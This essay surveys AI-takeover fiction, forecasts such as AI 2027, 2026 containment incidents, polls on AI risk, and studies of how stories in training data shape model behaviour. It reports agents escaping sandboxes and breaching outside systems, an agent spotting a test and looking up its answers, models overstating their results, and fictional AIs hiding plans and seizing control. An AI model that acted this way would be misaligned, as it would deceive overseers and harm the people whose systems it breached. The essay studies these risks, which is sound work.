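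Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book is mostly argument, with one long story in the middle. In the story, a company called Galvanic lets its new AI, Sable, think about mathematical problems overnight on a vast number of chips. Sable realizes that it would do better with more freedom and hides this from its makers. Copies of it later escape, and it secretly gathers money and helpers. It releases a disease that leaves the survivors dependent on AI. Sable then becomes superintelligent, uses up the Earth and sends probes to other stars.

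| Story | The experiment | What fails | From the failure to takeover | Does it reach space? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gwern | A small research run with live internet access | Nobody is watching when the AI copies itself out | About a week | Launches within a month |
| *AI 2027*, the worse ending | AIs that automate AI research | A committee keeps using an AI it has reason to distrust | About two months to lose control; people die in 2030 | Yes, from about 2030 |
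| Growiec | A commercial assistant, with a successor in training | The AI attacks its maker and copies itself out | Undated; apparently months | It is designing spacecraft |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | A new AI reasoning overnight on many chips | It hides its plans, and copies get out | Undated; long enough for robots to replace many workers | Yes, probes to other stars |

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the details of their story are guesses and only the ending is a prediction. They compare this to playing a much stronger chess program, where you can expect to lose without knowing the moves. Their position is reasonable, but it makes the story almost impossible to test, because nothing that happens before the ending could count against it. *AI 2027* instead makes specific predictions that events could prove wrong.

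### How the forecast held up

The most obvious criticism of *AI 2027* was about its date. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025), which had co-written the supporting forecast, thought AI programmers better than any human would take about three times as long to arrive as the rest of the team expected. In November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI. Their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not to exist, were somewhat later. A careful reader could have found this out before the note, but many people must have taken the title as the forecast.

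In February 2026 the AI Futures Project assessed its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Measured progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The best score on a well-known programming test was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. The team also admitted that a graph they had shared contained an error. At 65% speed, with some allowance for slower growth in computers and staff, the transition from automated programming to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

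The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research. When the blog Second Thoughts drew attention to it, a member of the team replied that it mostly reflected a lower estimate of the starting point, rather than slow growth since. If so, the scenario's main mistake here was to overestimate how much AI was already speeding up research in 2025.

By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had raised the overall pace to between 70% and 90%. It also recorded a clear miss, as there was no sign of China merging its AI companies' research, which happens in mid-2026 in the scenario. The model behind the forecasts now also allowed for the time needed to retrain an AI with each new method, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely.

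Publishing these marks is admirable, but they mainly cover revenue, computing power, test scores and similar quantities up to 2026, which the team had predicted largely by extending existing trends. The frightening part begins in 2027 and depends on Agent-4 having hidden goals and on a committee misjudging them. Forecasting OpenAI's revenue well is little evidence that either would happen. A long chain of events is also less likely than it feels to a reader. If a plot has ten steps and each is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the whole plot has about an 11% chance.

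The team revised the story as well as the dates. In the original story, OpenBrain leads its American rivals by three to nine months, but in early 2026 the real leaders were within about two months of each other. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two competitors only a month behind. In July 2026 the team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what they would like to happen. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a decade of safety work. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), Kokotajlo said companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained AI. That openness would have helped the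 committee, since outsiders could have examined the evidence against Agent-4.

### Intelligence Rising

Tabletop exercises like those behind *AI 2027* are closely related to role-playing games. One such exercise, *Intelligence Rising*, is now held regularly. Shahar Avin, Ross Gruetzemacher, James Fox and others developed it to let officials, company staff and researchers act out an AI race. Teams play governments and AI companies. Each turn they choose research and other actions, such as making treaties, passing laws or spying, and facilitators decide how the world responds. The players are in the position of the people who caused the Fall in *Eclipse Phase*, ten years before that game begins.

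Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Alexander Saeri described 43 games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). In the games, races between teams made the world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but found them hard to keep. Computer security mattered a great deal because a team could erase a rival's lead by stealing its work. Unexpected crises sometimes changed the course of a game. The organisers also saw repeated tension between the aims of companies and those of their governments.

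All of these patterns also appear in *AI 2027*, including the theft of an AI by China. This is weaker support than it looks, because the organisers wrote the rules, decided what happened when the rules didn't cover a situation, and based their findings on their own impressions of the games. The players also knew that powerful AI was coming, because the game is about it. Still, the exercises test whether intelligent people who can see a race developing will stop it, which a novelist can't test alone. Many players found stopping the race difficult even when nothing real was at stake.

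### What got out in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's November article "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach". The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and admitted that the company had responded inadequately, according to a Russian report in The Geek, *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*.

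In July, OpenAI models escaped a sealed testing area and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were running without their usual safety restrictions because OpenAI had expected the testing area to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. This left little protection when the testing area failed. The safeguards on Fornjot were not independent of one another either. Other companies had similar trouble. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system after a testing contractor made a setup error, according to Rep. Lieu's office's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

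OpenAI responded by pausing one kind of training for two weeks and keeping its largest planned run on hold, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. Under a new rule, described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring software must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff must pause the work immediately if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. LevAIthan's managers had the opposite rule, and kept the machine running until they could show that the alarm was real. OpenAI's rule is clearly better, although Clippy escapes in much less than the hour it allows.

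In the next breach, on September 20, OpenAI had asked an agent in training to identify a person from biographical clues in a blog post. The agent was supposed to work from a stored copy of the web. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, it guessed that the question came from a published test for AI agents and searched a copy of that test for the answer. It also reached the live internet and used a public chatbot.

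IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI as saying that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI discovered the breach itself and made it public within about a week. It stopped that training run, then paused training and evaluation of all its most capable models until October 1, and decided never to resume training the model involved. Its scoring system had correctly penalised the behaviour, but this was evidently not enough to prevent it.

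Of all the stories, *Think Before Asking* most resembles this incident. The agent left its enclosure to look for an answer that it could not find in the material inside. Nobody had given it a grand ambition, and it had no apparent wish to be free. Like Sandberg's Oracle, it also noticed that its task was a test. The resemblance ends there, because the agent did not take over the computers it reached, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it copied or improved itself. The September breach led to a security review rather than the growth that normally follows a breach in fiction.

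OpenAI had cut back its models' connections after July, keeping a few for purposes such as recording results. In the review, it had AI agents attack the remaining services, and they found weaknesses in almost every one, Business Standard reports. On October 23 two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several more, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

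OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, a precaution that Gwern's MoogleBook rejected because an old copy of the web would make poor training material. In "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026), OpenAI adds that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That time doesn't include noticing and reporting the problem, which took far longer in these incidents. It is sensible to test containment with the model that is best at hacking, but OpenBrain put Agent-4 in charge of its security for the same reason.

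The pauses are also slight evidence against *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain's managers refuse to stop because a rival is two months behind. OpenAI stopped some of its work twice without waiting for anyone else. In August its main competitor, Anthropic, said that its own most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two months earlier Anthropic had called for a global pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But the September pause lasted only 11 days, less than a fifth of a two-month lead. OpenBrain's safety team wanted to go back to an older AI and design a new one, a choice nobody has yet faced in public.

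### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The breaches would matter less without growth, and the speed of that growth varies widely among the dated stories. Clippy's computing power grows about 100,000-fold in a week, doubling about every ten hours. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026) that the length of software task an AI can complete half the time was doubling about every 3.6 months. Computing power and task length are different quantities, but Clippy's computing power doubles about 260 times as fast as the task length METR measured.

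METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete by the time a skilled person would need for them. That length was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. Doubling every 3.6 months is about tenfold growth a year. If that pace continued, AI would manage tasks that take a person a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in the autumn of 2028.

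An intelligence explosion would shorten this doubling time. It does seem to have shortened since March 2025, when METR put it at about seven months. But AI companies also spent far more on computers and staff over that period, which could have the same effect.

A more direct measure is how much faster AI makes the people who build it, but estimates differ greatly. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff thought AI made them about four times as fast at programming, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. An experiment by METR found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo settles on an estimate of twice as fast.

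*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses a formula to turn such estimates into dates. If u is the current speed-up and u − 1 doubles every T months, the speed-up reaches 20 after T × log₂(19/(u − 1)) months. The team thinks that at about that point, a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI.

| Present speed-up | Doubling time | Months until it reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Anthropic's staff) | 3.5 months | about 9 |
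| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | about 21 |
| 1.2 (the top of METR's range) | 5 months | about 33 |

Counted from August 2026, these run from the spring of 2027 to the spring of 2029. The whole range is much slower than Clippy, though still much faster than most people assume when they plan their careers. It covers only programming. A research team whose programmers are 20 times as fast still has to choose good experiments and wait for the results.

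Choosing good experiments seems to be harder for AI. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found, which the models had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better but already knew about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence. This is only one task, and the models are improving quickly, but the result is relevant to the story because Clippy invents better methods between Tuesday and Thursday.

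In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, as Decrypt reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". In an interview published on November 29, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the laboratory, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International.

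The October report deserves more weight because it rests on measurements, while an executive has reasons to sound impressive. Both statements may still be true. Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps build its successors, which is much less than an AI that redesigns itself alone. And if each improvement is harder to find than the last, a laboratory might need more and more help from its AI just to keep improving at the same rate.

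## What the public expects of runaway AI, and what part stories play

Few people outside the field follow doubling times, but most have some idea of an AI getting out of control. The stories are mostly poor evidence of what that idea is, because their plots reflect what seemed plausible, or at least fun, to people who had thought about the subject for years. Vinge was a mathematician, Hogan was an engineer, Sandberg studied oracles professionally, and *AI 2027* is the work of people who forecast AI for a living.

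Their audiences were also small. *Universal Paperclips* counts as a hit, but even if all 450,000 of its early players had been American adults, a poll of 2,000 American adults would have included only about three of them. It would probably include nobody who has played *Think Before Asking*, but many people who have watched Skynet start a nuclear war. Finding out what the public expects requires asking people directly, and American pollsters did so almost weekly in the autumn of 2026.

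### From 27% to 73%

In late October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) surveyed 1,770 American adults, with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Android Central reported that 63% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% thought it was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. At least 10% therefore thought loss of control was likely but did not say the same of humanity's destruction. In the same poll, 60% thought AI would help to solve problems such as curing cancer. Since 60% and 53% add up to 113%, at least 13% expected AI both to help solve such problems and to destroy humanity. These expectations are compatible, because an AI could do one before the other.

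Other pollsters got very different numbers. Jain (2026) reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival. A poll for Politico, described in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), fell in between.

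| Poll | Date | Sample | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI |
| Yahoo/YouGov | October 2025 | 1,770 adults | 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity |
| Politico, in The Blaze | September 2026 | 2,064 adults | 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity |
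| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Adults nationwide | 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival |

Most of this spread probably comes from the polls asking different questions. A person can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was above 10%. Someone who put that chance at 15% would count as worried in Quinnipiac's poll but not in Jain's.

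Headlines then widen the gap. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) took its figure from the Politico poll by adding the 17% who thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, the 20% who saw a significant risk and the 26% who saw a moderate one. Without the moderate group, the total is 37%. Both totals are correct, but the pollsters didn't ask what probability people meant by "moderate", which could be 2% to one person and 40% to another.

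People also find it easier to agree with a statement than to disagree with it. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to digital minds, found that 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development. When it asked whether people opposed such regulation, 37% said they did. The two figures should add up to about 100%, so the wording alone accounts for roughly eight points.

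### What worries people more

More Americans worry about people using AI to do harm than about an AI acting on its own, as it does in escape stories. When a Quinnipiac University poll asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on 2,051 interviews in mid-September, found that most people worried that AI would act by itself to harm people, and even more worried that somebody would use it to do so.

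A third of the public is still a lot of people, and they had reasons that month. OpenAI's models had broken out of a test over the summer, a researcher had publicly left Anthropic over the danger of extinction, and several companies were calling for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which 69% said they had followed the news about those calls. By October, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

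The alarming news seems to have changed general attitudes only a little. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, but with samples of that size the difference could easily be chance. In Quinnipiac's polling, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had hardly changed since March.

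Expecting extinction does not seem to make people treat AI as an urgent issue, either. Only 6% of Jain's voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off their list, so only about 2% thought it likely and listed AI. That is roughly one in 13 of those who expected extinction, barely more than the rate among all voters, though the comparison is rough because the numbers are rounded.

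One explanation is that answering "likely" in a poll has no consequences for the respondent. Another is that people do believe it and see nothing they could do about it, which would fit what British respondents told researchers some years earlier. Germans also seem to separate what they expect from what they want. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,100 of them to rate statements about what AI might do in the next decade. How likely they thought an outcome was had no significant effect on how they valued it.

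### How soon people expect superintelligence

*Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023) describes a special wave of the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asked 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023 when they expected advanced AI. The sample was chosen to match the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income. The median forecasts were two years for artificial general intelligence (AGI), five for human-level AI and five for superintelligence.

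Taken literally, these answers imply a very fast takeoff, since human-level AI and superintelligence arrive together. The Sentience Institute interprets them to mean that people expect AI to become general first, then reach human and superhuman level soon after. Respondents probably had nothing that specific in mind.

The survey deliberately left the terms undefined. Many researchers use "AGI" and "human-level AI" almost interchangeably, yet the public expected them to arrive three years apart. The median times also exclude everyone who answered "never", which makes them shorter.

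People give very different answers when the question includes a definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert gave even odds of this happening in 2030 or earlier. The median for superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predictions, was 2028, and the public's was 2037.

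Taken together, the two surveys suggest that the typical American expects superintelligence in 2028, nine years before an AI that can reliably do a programmer's day of work. The surveys covered different people three years apart, but a change of mood doesn't explain why the more advanced AI would come first. The word "superintelligence" seems to make people imagine something, perhaps from a film, while a list of software tasks makes them think about software. The short timelines in AIMS are good evidence that people feel something big is close, but poor evidence that they believe in an intelligence explosion.

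Even so, the public's dates deserve to be taken seriously. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that in a 2018 survey, Americans gave a 50% chance that machines would be better than the typical person at almost all economically important tasks by 2026. That year is nearly over, and machines still can't do most physical jobs, but one miss doesn't discredit a 50% forecast. In another study from that period, the median expert expected such machines by 2061 and the median non-expert by 2039. In 2023, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The definitions differ, so we can't measure the change exactly, but experts' dates have moved closer to those of non-experts.

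AIMS also shows how answers to the same question can differ with the survey around it. In April 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Pauketat and colleagues repeated the question within weeks, in a long survey largely about the dangers of AI, and got 52%. Some of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion, which can shift within months. YouGov (2025) recorded a rise in this concern between March and June of 2025.

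### Thirty years of newspapers

Polls on runaway AI barely existed before the 2010s, so studies of earlier decades need other evidence. Fast and Horvitz (2017) used the *New York Times* in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*. They collected more than three million articles published from 1986 to 2016 and picked out over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was and noted which hopes and fears it expressed.

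The fear of losing control of AI more than tripled as a share of articles about AI, compared with the 1980s, but optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. The increase also started from a low base. The workers found 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year, and one worker's vote was enough to count as a mention. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on a different fear, military uses of AI, about one in five of the marked paragraphs did not express it.

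The study of newspapers' views on real AI defined loss of control as humans losing control of powerful AI systems, but took both its examples, Skynet and *Ex Machina*, from films. This may reflect how few real examples there were in 2016 more than the influence of cinema.

In the same newspaper, science fiction's association with AI, measured by the keywords that editors attached to articles, was strongest in the early 1990s, well before worry about control rose. If films and novels were driving the worry directly, the two would probably have risen together. The worry more likely grew because AI began to work. Coverage of AI took off in late 2009, around the revival of neural networks and after a front-page story about computer scientists debating the risks.

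*"Scary Robots"* (2019) is the best early survey about the stories themselves. Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal presented a representative sample of about 1,000 people in Britain with eight common narratives about AI. Four were hopeful, and each had a dark counterpart. For example, the hope that AI will give people power over others was paired with the fear that AI will rise against them. Only the hopes for an easier life and a longer one produced more excitement than concern.

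In Cave, Coughlan and Dihal's survey, as summarised by Brauner and colleagues, about half the respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter thought of robots. Many felt powerless because they believed that companies and governments would decide how AI developed regardless of their views. Because the survey supplied the narratives, it establishes that people find the uprising story worrying when they are shown it, but not how often they worry about it unprompted.

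### Does fiction cause the fear?

In the 2023 AIMS data, Pauketat and colleagues found that people who identified more strongly as science-fiction fans tended to trust AI more, feel more positive about it and care more about how people treat it. If films frightened people about AI, fans should have been the most frightened, but they weren't. People who thought reality was coming to resemble science fiction did see slightly more risk from AI, but they also trusted it more, and the link with trust was stronger. The survey put the questions about fiction near the end so that they could not influence earlier answers.

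This correlation counts against the view that Hollywood has scared everyone, but films may still have made people more afraid of AI. People who like technology are more likely to become fans, and without the films they might have trusted AI even more. Frightened people may also avoid frightening films. A correlation can't separate these possibilities, and Pauketat and colleagues say that experiments are needed to do so.

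The 2024 wave adds a similar hint. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026), in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, compared their usual sample with 1,510 people from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid volunteers. The volunteers read and watched more about AI and felt less threatened by it, and the analysis attributes part of the difference in threat to how much they read and watched. But the question grouped films and comics with news, product descriptions and scientific papers, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of stories. The two samples also differed significantly on 82% of the questions, even after weighting, which matters because many psychological experiments rely on websites like Prolific.

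Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter ran the most relevant experiment, in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No* (2018). They asked Americans which films they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Those who had watched more films about frightening armed AI were more opposed to such weapons, though this finding is only another correlation.

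In the experimental part, Young and Carpenter mentioned popular films to some respondents, chosen at random, before asking their opinion of the weapons. This reminder strengthened opposition among people who had already seen a lot of these films. Because it was assigned at random, it must have caused the difference. The result suggests that fiction can leave an impression that a later cue brings out, at least for a few minutes and among fans.

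The experiment doesn't show how those people would have felt if they had never seen films such as *The Terminator*, because it didn't control who had seen them. It also concerned weapons, which kill people when they work as intended. Someone could oppose autonomous weapons and still dismiss the idea of a question-answering machine that takes the solar system apart.

More recent work has used news rather than fiction. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed headlines to 10,800 people across three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but no less worried about present problems such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater concern throughout. A few lines of text can therefore change opinion on the subject, but fiction may not have the same effect, because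 readers have reason to believe a headline and know that a story is invented. Pauketat (2026), in *2025 End of Year Summary*, lists the effects of AI narratives among the Sentience Institute's current projects but reports no results yet.

A better experiment would recruit a few thousand people who had never read an escape story and give half of them one, perhaps Gwern's, and the other half a story of similar length about something else. A month later, researchers would ask both groups the same questions about AI. The delay matters because nearly any vivid story could produce a difference after five minutes.

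There are other reasons to doubt that fiction is the main source of public concern about AI. *The Terminator* came out in 1984, so it can't by itself explain why concern rose between one spring and summer. Attitudes also differ among countries where American films are popular. Brauner and colleagues cite a survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries, in which Americans, Canadians and Australians mostly called AI worrying and futuristic, while people in India, Brazil and Nigeria were more excited. The same review cites a study of headlines before and after ChatGPT's release, which found that coverage became more frequent and more negative.

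The most plausible account is that news determines when people worry about AI, and fiction helps shape what they imagine when they do. This would fit both the reminder experiment and the odd gap between "superintelligence" and a day of programming. It is still a guess, because nobody has tested the two influences against each other.

### Whether films mislead

Researchers, including the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, have complained for years that films about AI give the public a false picture. In 2015 a teacher asked the physicist Stephen Hawking online how to handle what the teacher called the Terminator conversation with students. Hawking answered that the real risk was competence rather than malice. He said a superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals differed from theirs. He compared this to someone who builds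 a hydroelectric dam and floods an anthill without hating ants.

Eden makes the fullest version of the complaint in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), a report for a think tank whose board included Sandberg. Eden writes that nearly every serious account of superintelligence rejects the idea of a robot uprising and sees the danger in the AI's indifference. On this view, the films' worst effect is to make clever people too relaxed, because critics attack the plot of *The Terminator* and believe they have refuted the research. They sometimes even attribute the plot to researchers who have gone out of their way to disown it.

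That part of the complaint is convincing. There is surprisingly little evidence for the other part, that the public has learned to fear a hateful machine. None of the pollsters who asked about extinction also asked why AI would destroy humanity. Somebody who answered "very likely" may have imagined Skynet, a paperclip factory, a stolen virus or nothing in particular. Asking why in a follow-up question would settle this and be more useful than collecting another round of percentages.

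Criticism of "fiction" as a whole is also too broad. SHODAN is openly malicious, but the network in Hogan's novel nearly kills a survey crew while efficiently clearing some ground, and Sandberg's Oracle bears nobody any ill will. Both stories make the same point as Hawking's anthill analogy, and Hogan's came 36 years before it. Eden accepts this, giving *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Ex Machina* as examples of subtler machines, and says that some stories have greatly improved people's understanding of AI risk. Hawking also used a film in a 2014 article with three other scientists, which began with *Transcendence*, a thriller then in cinemas, and warned readers not to dismiss the subject as science fiction.

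Huw Price, a philosopher who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has gone further, defending the imagination behind such films as a useful guide. His case is strongest for events that have never happened. There were no statistics on escaped AIs in 1979, so a safety engineer could either imagine how an AI might resist a shutdown or ignore the question. Hogan imagined it in enough detail that a reader could dispute specifics, such as the cables and repair drones.

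Stories are much better for identifying possible AI failures than for judging how likely they are. The breach of September 20, when an OpenAI agent in training reached the live internet, resembled *Think Before Asking*, but writers have produced hundreds of AI stories with many different failures, and some were bound to resemble whatever happened. A story counts as a successful prediction only if someone picked it out beforehand. Bengio's complaint and Price's defence are therefore compatible if people use stories to decide what to check and something else to decide how much to worry. Bengio himself has warned since 2023 that people could lose control of AI, while still disliking *The Terminator*.

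### Good-story bias

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom named the underlying problem "good-story bias". Much of what people hear about the future comes from novels, films and television, and a scenario they have seen many times feels realistic because it is familiar. People should therefore suspect that they overestimate the likelihood of any future that makes a good story.

Bostrom notes that almost no films show humanity dying out suddenly, without warning, and with nothing to replace it, because they would be dull. Yet he thinks this may be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots. He suggests believing dramatic scenarios a little less and boring ones a little more.

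Bostrom concluded that correcting for this bias moves probability from interesting disasters to boring ones, and might raise the total probability of disaster. A story needs characters who survive long enough to have a plot, so it tends to include a warning, a weak point and somebody in the right place. Vinge had to invent new laws of physics to keep his characters alive. People who have absorbed many such plots may well expect a warning and a weak point in real life.

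The bias also favours the escape itself, because a machine getting past its guards makes a better scene than an office that gradually stops checking what its software does. People probably also underrate the future in which self-improvement runs into diminishing returns and nothing much happens, since that makes a dull story too. Correcting for the bias therefore means treating exciting outcomes as less likely, whichever side of the argument about AI they support.

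The polls may show this bias. Anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that *some* technology will, because AI is a technology. But when YouGov asked about "a technology" in another survey, only 41% were concerned, fewer than the 46% who had been concerned about AI in 2023. The samples and dates differ, so this could be a coincidence. But psychologists have often found that people judge a specific danger more likely than a general one, even when the general one includes it, because the specific one is easier to picture. For the same reason, a long, detailed plot like that of *AI 2027* feels more likely than it is.

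Familiarity alone can't explain what people fear, however. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 Americans could choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% included nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. Films have depicted all three, but people also know of real missiles, heatwaves and a real pandemic.

### AI models that learn from the stories

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* is probably in the training data of many language models, though few people have read it. It is free on the web, like *Friendship is Optimal* and *AI 2027*, and companies train their models on huge amounts of web text. Gwern built this into the plot by having HQU turn on its makers partly because its training text included a story about an AI that did.

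A language model first learns to continue text, including text about what AIs do. When a company then asks it to act as an AI, that text is an obvious source for how to behave. If most of it is about betrayal, warnings about dangerous AI could help to make AI dangerous.

Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and varying how much of the training text was about AIs behaving well or badly. Adding documents about misbehaving AIs made the models' test answers noticeably worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of bad answers from 45% to 9%. The later training usually used to turn a model into an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

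This is a far cleaner test of the influence of stories than researchers can run on people. Tice and colleagues could train otherwise identical models on different documents, while Young and Carpenter had no such control over their filmgoers. But the models were small by 2026 standards, and the added documents were synthetic, made for the experiment. The result doesn't show that any particular novel has corrupted any particular AI.

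Companies could remove stories like Gwern's from the training text, but a model that had never met the idea of an AI escaping would be less useful to people trying to prevent an escape. Adding good examples looks more promising, given how far the rate of bad answers fell. Companies can produce as many of these as they like, and writers needn't stop writing frightening stories about AI.

"Teaching Claude Why" (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes a similar experiment by Anthropic on older versions of Claude. The models were tested on fictional dilemmas in which they could misbehave. Training the model to advise *other people* on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did documents about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

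When Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious method, training a model directly on cases like those in the test, its score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not. It had apparently learned how to behave in that sort of test. A developer who relied on scores from familiar dilemmas would face a milder form of the problem with Sandberg's Oracle, which recognised that it was being tested. The stories and the advice may have worked better because they included reasons that apply in more than one situation.

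It is still uncertain how widely such lessons generalize. In "Interpretability team priorities update" (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This doesn't contradict the May results, which compared methods and found some that generalized unusually well. But Lindsey was describing such efforts in general, seven months later and at the same company, so a model trained on stories about kind robots may not behave kindly when it has unsupervised access to a poorly secured server.
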